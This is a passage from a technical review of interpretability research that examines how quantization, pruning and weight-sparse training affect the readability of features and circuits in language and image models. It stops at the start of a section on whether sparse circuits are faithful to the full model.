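The percentages depend on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 62% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.9, 80% with 0.8, and 44% with 0.95. Most of the features that failed at 6 bits were blurred rather than lost. In Gemma, 6-bit rounding degraded 48.7% of features and damaged none. Damage became common only at 4 bits, where it affected 54.7% of features. Duan used the simplest form of rounding, and the methods engineers use in practice usually do less harm at 4 bits.

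### Rounding and pruning harm the same features

A feature's strength largely determines whether it survives rounding. When Gemma was rounded to 6 bits, 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan suggests that rounding slightly disturbs activations everywhere, which obscures weak features but not strong ones. If so, rounding selects features by strength, which gives no reason to expect the surviving features to be easier to interpret.

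Pruning had almost the same effect. Duan set the smallest weights in each model to zero, about one in six, until perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit version. Of the features harmed by at least one method, 79% in Gemma and 86% in Pythia were harmed by both. In Gemma, pruning harmed 61.4% of features and rounding harmed 48.7%, so 79% is about the highest overlap possible, and pruning harmed almost every feature that rounding did. The order of features by amount of harm was also nearly the same for both methods, with a correlation of 0.98.

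Lightly rounding a trained model's weights and lightly pruning its connections therefore seem to have similar effects. We can infer little about stronger sparsity from this, though, because a neuron with 2,000 inputs would still have more than 1,600 of them after this pruning.

### What happens to neurons at 4 and 8 bits

Rounding might also simplify a model by switching off some neurons or making its decisions depend on fewer of them. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, looked for such changes in six language models with 2.7 to 7 billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They examined only the first, middle and last layers to save computation.

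They first counted dead neurons, which someone trying to understand the network could ignore because their activations stay at or near zero on every input in a dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In Phi-2's first layer, the share stayed at about 21.5%. The other models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

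They next counted salient neurons in five of the models, using yes-or-no questions. A neuron is salient if its estimated contribution to an answer is more than 80% of the largest in its layer.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

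Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding spreads decisions over more neurons in small models and fewer in large ones, with Llama as an exception. Five models are too few to establish such a pattern. The largest drop, in Mistral at 4 bits, came almost entirely from the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142.

They also expected rounding to make more neurons redundant, because different weights can round to the same value. They counted pairs of neurons whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.8, ignoring the sign. In Phi-2 the number fell from 907,352 pairs at 16 bits to 781,583 at 4 bits, while in Llama-2-7B it rose from 21,644 to 23,315.

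Singh and Sajjad found no drastic change overall, which seems to conflict with Duan's results at 4 bits. However, they used a better 4-bit format, and accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 4 percentage points. They also compared totals, which can stay the same while individual neurons change. For example, rounding could change which neurons in a layer are dead without changing how many are dead. None of these counts shows whether a neuron has one meaning or several.

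Rounding may also affect the explanations a model writes about its own answers. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, asked 48 people to rate explanations from three sizes of Qwen2.5. The raters found the explanations from rounded models less coherent and less trustworthy, by up to 8.5%. These ratings are only indirect evidence about the model's mechanisms, because its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

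### Training a new SAE on the compressed model

The fixed-SAE test can't find new features, but a second SAE trained on the compressed model could. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the two approaches after removing half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, but didn't test rounded models.

The pruning method was Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.1 on an input typically around 10 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 on an input around 1 scores 0.5. Wanda would therefore remove the 0.5 weight before the 0.1 weight, whereas magnitude pruning, which ranks weights by size alone, would remove the 0.1 weight first.

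The original SAE still worked well on the pruned models. In the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, it accounted for 86.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 88.3% for an SAE trained on the pruned model. The gap was larger for the MLP's outputs, where the original SAE accounted for 63.1% and the newly trained one for 75.0%. Setting a quarter of the original SAE's own weights to zero also made little difference.

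Gupte and colleagues also tested whether each SAE keeps separate facts in separate features, since reconstructing activations is different from having clear features. They edited features to change one fact about a city or a Nobel laureate, such as a city's country, and checked whether other facts about the same city or laureate stayed the same. In the residual stream, the new SAE did better than the original on all three facts about cities but worse on all three about laureates. On MLP outputs, the original did better on all six. For a city's country, it scored 0.55 and the new SAE scored 0.19.

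A new SAE could find any clear features that pruning might have exposed, but this one showed no consistent improvement. This evidence is limited, because a new SAE may do badly due to problems in its own training. In the comparison on MLP outputs, the pruned model's loss without any SAE should also be the same in every run, but Gupte and colleagues list it as 5.06 for the original SAE and 3.13 for the others. They ran every SAE only on the pruned model, so the scores can't show whether its features are more separate than the original model's.

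### Which features survive heavier pruning

Borobia and colleagues pruned three language models without retraining them, using magnitude pruning and Wanda to remove up to 60% of the weights. They trained new SAEs on each version and compared the directions of the features. They counted two features as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart and their cosine similarity was at least 0.7 (identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1).

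| Model and method | Weights removed | Perplexity, before and after | Features matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude | 30% | 64 → 333 | 52.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda | 30% | 64 → 822 | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, magnitude | 30% | 410 → 2,359 | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda | 30% | 410 → 489 | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude | 50% | 18 → 2,583 | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda | 50% | 18 → 53 | 71.1% |

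Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every such comparison. In Gemma 3 with 60% of its weights removed, 17.3% of features matched after Wanda and 1.2% after magnitude pruning.

Rare features survived pruning much more often than frequent ones. When Borobia and colleagues removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell at each step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. The researchers suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many other computations share, while rare ones use more specialized weights. If so, a pruned model might keep its most specific features, which are often the easiest to name.

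Several problems weaken these findings. The first is that an SAE's features depend heavily on its random starting weights. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model from different starting weights, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. The much higher survival rates come from comparing SAEs that began from the same weights. Borobia and colleagues argue that the gap shows that survival is real, but the shared start could produce many of the matches.

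The SAEs' shared starting point could also help explain why rare features seem to survive pruning so well. In this kind of SAE, a feature's direction changes mainly when the feature is active. A rare feature's direction is updated less often, so it may end up close to where it began. Two SAEs with the same start would then agree on that feature regardless of what pruning did to the model. Duan's test avoids this problem by using a single SAE. Frequent features were also more vulnerable in that test, but peak activation predicted survival better than rarity did.

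The other difficulty is that many of the pruned models barely worked. Removing 30% of Llama's weights with Wanda did little damage, raising its perplexity from 17.7 to 20.9. But removing half of Gemma 3's weights raised its perplexity from 64 to 34,020 with Wanda and to more than a million with magnitude pruning. We can learn little about practical compression from the features that such a damaged model loses.

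The paper says that Wanda consistently harmed performance less, but its perplexity figures for Gemma 3 show that Wanda harmed performance more when it removed 20%, 30% or 40% of the weights. At 30%, Wanda preserved more features but left the model with more than twice the perplexity. Low reconstruction error can also be misleading. A Google SAE trained on the original Gemma 3 explained 97.6% of the variance in the activations of the version whose perplexity was 34,020, even though that version no longer worked.

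### Surviving features may not be the important ones

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive pruning matter most to the model's predictions. They removed each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features in turn and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In the original Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched. The largest difference between the two groups in any of the three models, before or after pruning, was 1.2%. They concluded that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

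The method may be unable to detect a difference, though. It removes a feature by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, minus that feature. For the original Gemma 3, this approximation misses 37% of the variance, so using it changes the predictions even if no feature is removed. As described, the procedure compares the result with the untouched model, so every measurement includes this error. The SAE also uses only 64 of its 9,216 features on any one token, so removing a feature often changes nothing. The near-identical averages may mostly measure the SAE's error. The results give no evidence that surviving features matter more, and only weak evidence that they don't.

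### Counting recognizable units in image networks

Researchers can test the clarity of features more directly in image networks, because they have large collections of pictures with labeled objects, textures and colors. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) considered whether pruning exposes a simpler function hidden by unnecessary weights, forces several concepts into the same units, or makes no difference.

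They used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image that activate a unit with the parts labeled as a given concept. For each unit, it marks the places where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. It then divides the area the marks and the label share by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as interpretable if this ratio is above 0.05. This standard is lenient, since an overlap of 96 pixels is enough when the marks and the label each cover 1,000.

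Frankle and Bau repeatedly pruned the smallest weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and retrained the remaining weights from near the start. This gave the network a chance to learn new features suited to its smaller size. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually with further pruning, along with accuracy. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still recognized the same concept.

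By this measure, pruning therefore made no difference to interpretability over a wide range and never improved it. But the measure can only detect concepts that someone has labeled, and it doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning, because a unit that matches one concept may also respond to others.

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, reached a similar result with GoogLeNet, another image classifier. Their measure, which doesn't need labels, tests how well a computer program standing in for an observer can predict a unit's response to new images, given examples that activate the unit strongly or weakly. The correlation between the share of weights removed and this score was 0.092, which they consider insignificant.

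They also found high scores in networks that classified only about 0.1% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. They point out that a network that mainly distinguishes colors could have very predictable units and still be useless as a classifier. Similarly, *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that some neurons came to respond to simple concepts such as colors after the researchers pruned a network and reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, without any further training. Units that people recognize are therefore not necessarily evidence that a network has learned an understandable way to do its task.

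### Sharper maps and blurrier concepts

Light pruning can improve saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, measured how much of each map fell on the object in the picture. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, both this measure and accuracy improved when about 15% and 26% of the weights were removed. ViT-B-32, an image transformer, showed no improvement at any level of pruning. However, a network that relies on the background should produce a map of the background, so a map that falls on the object isn't necessarily more faithful.

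Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, tested the faithfulness of saliency maps by removing the pixels they highlighted and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. Faithfulness improved most after pruning about 20% of the weights for one kind of map, and 50% to 70% for another.

They also extracted the main visual concepts that a ResNet-18 used to recognize parachutes. In the original network, these were mostly bright canopies against a clear sky. After 30% of the weights were pruned, the concepts began to mix parts of parachutes with unrelated textures and water. After 70% were pruned, most of the concepts were mixed or irrelevant, although the network's accuracy had only fallen from 84.2% to 84.0%.

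This result differs from Frankle and Bau's, which found that recognizable units declined only when accuracy did. The parachute evidence is weaker because it comes from visually inspecting a single class, but it can show mixing of concepts that a count of units passing a lenient test can miss. Together, the studies suggest that light pruning does little harm to image features and sometimes helps, while heavy pruning can mix concepts before accuracy drops.

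### Making only the last layer sparse

Pruning has most clearly helped people when researchers pruned only the final layer. In ResNet-50, earlier layers compute 2,048 features of an image, and the final layer scores each class with a weighted sum of them. With 1,000 classes, this layer has about two million weights.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features unchanged and fitted a new final layer. For a simple linear prediction with weights β, their method minimizes

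(average squared error) / 2 + λ · [(1 - α)/2 · (sum of β²) + α · (sum of |β|)]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two parts. The part that penalizes absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero. The resulting classifier used only 20 to 30 features per class and was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.0% for the original.

The shorter list of features was also a more faithful summary. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights for each class in the original classifier, its accuracy fell to 58.5%. When they removed those ten instead, accuracy was still 55.2%, so the features with the largest weights were neither sufficient nor necessary for its performance. With the sparse layer, accuracy was 69.8% using only the ten largest weights and 10.8% without them.

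Large weights in a dense layer can be misleading because they may cancel out. Suppose features a and b are nearly equal on every image. The weights 3 and -2 then give almost the same score as 1 and 0, but the first pair makes b look like evidence against the class. The sparse fit avoids such cancellation because it penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 5 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Cancellation may explain why one of the main features that a dense layer used to detect positive movie reviews responded to negative words.

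To test people's understanding, Wong and colleagues showed online workers five of the features used for a class, with their weights and pictures of what activates them, but not the class's name. The workers then chose which of three images they thought the model would score highest for that class. Over about 1,000 tasks for each model, they were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Five features are a large share of the 20 or 30 the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny share of the dense layer's 2,048, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of a short list, as with the apnea score.

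The sparse layer also helped uncover a fault in a model for detecting toxic comments. The model had received extra training to stop it from treating words for identity groups as signs of toxicity, but the features in its sparse layer suggested that it now treated them as signs that a comment was harmless. When Wong and colleagues added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the model with the sparse layer switched to "not toxic" 74.4% of the time. The model with its original dense layer did so 62.2% of the time, so it had the fault too.

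A sparse final layer can help even though the layers beneath it are unchanged. Each remaining connection links a feature to a class that already has a name, so only a few features need interpreting. A person can guess what each feature stands for from examples, without knowing how the network computes it. The sparse layer for "quill", for example, used a feature that seemed to detect feathery textures. That helps explain why the network called an image a quill, but not how it detects feathers or what else might activate the feature. Between two hidden layers, neither end of a connection has a name, so the same amount of pruning would help much less.

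Features can also remain polysemantic when the final layer is very simple. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) studied image classifiers in which every final-layer weight is either 0 or 1 and each class uses at most five features. After choosing these connections, the training procedure adjusts the features to suit their classes. In such a network trained on pictures of birds and cars, some features still responded to both certain birds and certain cars.

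Norrenbrock and colleagues separated these meanings by looking at the layers below. For each image that activated a feature, they recorded which ReLUs were on, then grouped images with similar patterns. These groups separated the birds from the cars perfectly. The team then connected each class to the relevant group instead of the whole feature, which removed many false activations for unrelated classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this shortened the lists of possible labels that the classifier gives when it is uncertain. Lists that included the correct label 88% of the time were 66% as long as before. The layers below already contained the information that distinguished the meanings, but making the final weights sparse and binary had not revealed it.

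## Does training a transformer with very few connections give readable circuits?

Light pruning leaves each neuron in a language model with more connections than a person can follow, and heavy pruning without retraining usually breaks the model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, from the embeddings to the output. They traced a few simple behaviors through these models weight by weight.

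### How the training works

The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Most have 8 layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The training data is 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by GPT-4 models. About 10 billion of these come from deliberately simple, repetitive programs, which the team hoped would make circuits easier to find in small models.

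Training starts from a dense network and, after each update, sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving the same share of nonzero weights in every matrix. A cut connection can return only if a single update makes its weight larger than the smallest one the matrix keeps. The share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to its target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

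In the study's sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights, to reduce the risk that it stops responding to any input. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes neurons with a few dozen connections each.

One component, a table of how much each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, stays dense. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry has an obvious meaning, and with the table storing common token pairs, the sparse weights don't have to.

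### Sparse weights or sparse activations?

Gao and colleagues restricted activations as well as weights. Wherever a module reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps the largest quarter of the values by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. This makes it harder to credit the results to sparse weights alone.

Their experiments only partly separate the effects of sparse weights from those of limiting activations. They varied the limit on activations while holding the total number of weights and the number of nonzero weights constant. A moderate limit improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but a strict limit made it worse. Sparse weights also had some effect of their own. As the weights became sparser, residual stream activity became more concentrated in a few channels, and more units could be active at once before the features became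 polysemantic.

Sparse activations can make neurons readable even if the weights are dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and at most 8 active at a time. For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description from examples, then used it to judge whether the neuron would respond to new text. Its judgments were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

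Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to preserve at least 95% of the probability the model gave its next token, and the median was 12. These circuits explain less than the ones Gao and colleagues found, because each covers a single prompt and leaves the attention modules whole. But they show that the limit on activations may be a large part of why neurons in a weight-sparse model are clear, so the case for sparse weights depends more on whether people can follow the connections between neurons.

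The direct test would use a weight-sparse model with no limit on activations. In *no_topk*, asher577 released a small model of this kind, with 1% of its weights nonzero, but gave no results on how readable it is.

### Measuring the size of a circuit

To compare models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. Each prompt has two versions that differ only in the detail that decides the answer.

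For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest circuit that can still do it. The program gives every node an on-off switch and adjusts the switches to minimize

(loss on the task) + c · (number of nodes left on)

The constant c sets how much the loss may rise for each node removed. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a module reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The same nodes are switched off for every prompt and every token position, so one circuit has to work for all prompts.

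The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that join two remaining nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Gao and colleagues average sizes across tasks with a geometric mean so that a few very large circuits don't dominate. The geometric mean of 10 and 1,000 edges, for example, is 100.

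### Smaller circuits than in dense models

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss (the error on ordinary Python code). The ratio was similar whether the team set a high or a low target for the loss on the tasks.

Part of this gap comes from counting edges. The pruning program removes nodes, and in a dense model the remaining nodes keep all their connections to one another. If 20 neurons all take input from the same 50 channels, a dense model has 1,000 edges between them. A model with one weight in ten nonzero would have about 100 edges between the same number of nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but the 16-fold ratio doesn't show how many fewer nodes the sparse model's circuit uses.

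An independent replication, Drori's *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), counted nodes instead. Drori trained sparse and dense models on short stories and tested them on three tasks. The sparse models needed fewer nodes to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. In the third task, deciding whether a sentence should end with a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and by a smaller margin than in the other two tasks.

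Drori also found that circuit size depends heavily on what happens to the removed nodes. Setting them to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages. The circuit for the pronoun task had around 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with averages. Node or edge counts are therefore comparable only between circuits pruned by the same method.

Gao and colleagues' circuits pass the usual ablation tests for both sufficiency and necessity. Freezing only the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the model, severely harms performance on the task. (Drori objects that pruning can produce circuits that the full model doesn't use.)

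Most of the circuits are still too large to read quickly. In the main scaling experiment, Gao and colleagues plot average circuit size on an axis from about 500 to 4,000 edges. They interpreted circuits by hand for three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing nodes that the program had kept but that made almost no difference.

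### Closing a string

The simplest of the three circuits closes strings. In Python, a string has to end with the same kind of quotation mark it began with, as in print("hello") and print('hello'). The model's vocabulary treats a parenthesis and the quotation mark beside it as one token, so there are two possible opening tokens and two matching closing ones.

The circuit relies on an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention module. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. In this circuit, the query, key and value are each a single number.

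The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in four steps:

1. The embedding of the opening token marks its type. One residual channel responds to double quotation marks and another to single ones.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP turn these into two new signals. A "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. A "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
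3. At the last token of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening token and largely ignores the text in between.
4. The head writes the classifier's value to the last token's residual stream. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

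To see why step 3 works, take a made-up example in which the opening token has a score of 6 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The opening token's share of the attention is e⁶ / (e⁶ + 10), or about 98%. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark, -1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about 0.98 for a double mark and -0.98 for a single mark.

Gao and colleagues checked some of these descriptions outside the task. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training data raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing the query's contribution raised it by 0.000147. A constant therefore accounts for about 82% of the query's effect, so describing the query as constant is a good approximation. The channel that the head writes to also keeps its meaning in ordinary code, where it is positive inside strings with double quotes, negative inside strings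 with single quotes and near zero elsewhere. The team picked this channel as a clear example, but some other nodes in the circuit respond to more than one thing.

The circuit's main components (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A person could inspect all 41, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without first choosing a task and collecting examples of it.

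### Counting brackets

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as [5, 3] ends with one, while a list of lists such as [[5, 3], [2, 8]] ends with two, which the model treats as a single token. The circuit is in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which has about 400 million weights, most of them zero.

In the first stage, the embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels. A value channel in a layer 2 head sums these channels, so it is active at every opening bracket.

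The same head then averages the bracket signal over all the text so far. Its query is almost zero, so every token gets nearly the same score and share of the attention. The head writes the average to another residual channel, and Gao and colleagues interpret the size of this number as the nesting depth.

A head in layer 4 turns the number into a yes-or-no decision by using it as a query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs attention when the scores are low. With a single earlier token, a score of s and a sink of c, the token's share is

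eˢ / (eˢ + eᶜ)

If c is 5, a score of 2 gives a share of about 5% and a score of 8 gives about 95%. The head therefore outputs almost nothing in a flat list. In a nested list it outputs a strong signal, which raises the score of the double closing bracket.

This account leaves out attention in layer 3, which strengthens the depth signal, and a later MLP, which adjusts the final scores. Gao and colleagues removed both and rescaled the remaining signals to compensate. To check that layer 3 was redundant, they replaced its contribution to the depth channel with a scaled copy of layer 2's. Over the training data, this raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They warn that rescaling freely can hide superposition.

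### Predicting the model's mistakes

The circuit's average measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, which is only a rough guide to depth. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a flat list of the same length has an average of 0.1. If the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, which is lower than the short flat list's, so no fixed threshold can give the right answer for both.

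Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists would make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. They tested the unpruned model on lists of up to about 70 elements. As the lists got longer, the signal in the depth channel weakened, and the model no longer gave the correct answer the higher probability. They also predicted that an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and make the model treat a flat list as nested. The model did close such a list with two brackets.

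These results are better evidence for the explanation than the ablation tests. They come from the intact model, on kinds of input that were not used to find the circuit, and an explanation that only sounded plausible would probably not have predicted both mistakes. The bracket circuit is therefore readable in the demanding sense that people used it to predict what the model would do in a new situation.

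Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they too use some kind of average, and that studying a sparse model can help researchers find weaknesses in dense ones. The dense models may still use a different circuit, since other mechanisms that collect information from the whole text could also weaken as the text gets longer.

### Tracking a variable's type

The third behavior is remembering whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. Gao and colleagues believe the model does this in two steps. Where the program first defines the variable, a head in layer 4 copies its name onto the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token carrying that name and copies the type from it. The team inferred this from the circuit's structure and presents it as a rough outline because not every part has a clear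 meaning.

The three circuits differ in how much a reader would have to sort through to find them without knowing the task:

| Behavior | Main parts in the explanation | Edges attached to those parts | Could someone find it without task examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 | Perhaps |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 | Probably not |
| Tracking a type | 7 attention channels | 100 | Possibly not |

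The bracket figure leaves out another 1,217 edges from the parts that the team simplified away. So even with only a few connections per unit, a circuit that can be explained in three sentences can have hundreds of edges around it. Most of these edges belong to other behaviors or have no known purpose.

### Wider models and the cost of sparsity

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights, out of totals from roughly 10 million to 1 billion. When they made the models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the predictions improved and the circuits got smaller.

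This happens because a wider network has more places to put each connection, so it can express more with the same number of connections. Choosing which 1 million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if there are 10 million to choose from, and about 11.4 million bits if there are 1 billion. A hundredfold increase in total weights also makes each layer about ten times as wide, so each neuron has about a tenth as many connections. This agrees with the smaller experiments on splitting neurons, in which removing connections separated features best when the network gained neurons at the same time.

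Gao and colleagues found that training the models for longer, on more data, improved their predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with the units designed for such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the units that can skip scattered zeros efficiently. Training also requires computing corrections for all the zeroed weights.

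Better software can recover some of the lost efficiency. Drori wrote a version of the training code and measured it running about three times faster than the original. But Gao and colleagues argue that even chips designed for sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense ones, because fetching each weight separately takes extra wiring.

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues hope to build a fully interpretable model only about as capable as GPT-3 and use it to learn what to look for in dense models. They have also linked sparse models to existing dense ones, with early results on two tasks.

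### What the circuits leave unexplained

For harder tasks, the circuits still contain polysemantic nodes. A concept is often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that training may favor a small amount of superposition even when connections are scarce, or that the models may be too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

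Some neurons in the Python model seem to have one meaning when their activation is positive and another when it is negative. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a public website that labels the model's neurons automatically. In one example, a neuron's strongest positive activations occur on the keyword "for" and its strongest negative ones on the function "sorted". This looks like the sharing in small networks, where a neuron can represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones. The labels come with a warning that nobody has fully validated them.

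Other nodes carry information in the size of their activation. The bracket circuit's depth signal has three meaningful levels, for text outside any list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Some attention keys grow steadily through the text, which lets the model attend more to recent tokens. People can understand both, but they have to explain how strongly each node responds as well as when it responds.

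Gao and colleagues tested how often a node's exact value matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values and measuring the loss on the task. The results varied a lot, but many circuits still worked. This restriction generally raised the loss less in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights. It also raised the loss less in models of the same total size with more nonzero weights, although their circuits were larger. Sparser weights therefore make circuits smaller but seem to make their signals less like simple on-off switches. Perhaps each signal has to carry more information when there are fewer connections.

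This finding complicates using circuit size to measure readability. A circuit with few edges may be harder to explain than you would expect from its size if each edge carries a finely graded number.

### Later work with weight-sparse training

Researchers haven't yet shown that the method works at a much larger scale. Gao and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2026 ICML paper that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Barez and colleagues reported the same limit in November 2026.

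Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied the training method to a different kind of problem: choosing the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Their models had 8 layers and about 416 million weights in total. After ordinary training, Sheng and Fu trained the models further on harder proofs, rewarding correct answers.

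Sheng and Fu set 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights to zero, far fewer than Gao and colleagues did in their sparsest models. At 90%, about 42 million weights are still nonzero, more than in the Python models, and a neuron that reads from 2,048 channels has about 205 connections. The experiment therefore can't show whether circuits stay readable in a model with that many nonzero weights when each neuron has only a handful of connections.

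Sheng and Fu found some evidence that sparse models separate related skills. Some proofs in their study needed a single rule, while others combined several. The circuits for combined proofs contained components that the single-rule circuits lacked. When Sheng and Fu removed these components from a sparse model, it got worse at combined proofs but stayed largely accurate on the single rules.

Their comparison of dense and sparse models gave a less certain result. The two seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule chose between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when the choice was random. Researchers' conclusions about whether training with sparse weights produces the same mechanism as ordinary training can therefore depend on details of how they extract and compare the circuits.

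Other researchers have used the released Python model to study parts smaller than a circuit. For instance, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests explanations of single weights.

No published study appears to have combined this training method with binary or ternary weights and then examined the circuits. The string circuit might still work with such weights, because its explanation depends mostly on their signs. The bracket circuit may be harder to preserve, because it has to keep the scores for flat lists below the attention sink and those for nested lists above it, even though all the nonzero weights in a matrix would have the same magnitude.

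## Do the explanations of sparse models hold up when tested?

A pruning program switches off nearly all of the model, and a researcher works out how the remaining circuit does the task. The resulting explanation describes this modified network. It is faithful to the full model only if the full model does the task in the same way, which the circuit's low loss on the task can't establish.

In February 2026, Drori confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones, then looked for differences between the circuits and the models. Drori's models had two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of short stories. In the sparse ones, between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero, so an average neuron read from roughly 8 to 16 channels of the residual stream. Four results suggest that the models don't work the way the circuits do, even though the circuits looked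 easy to interpret.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

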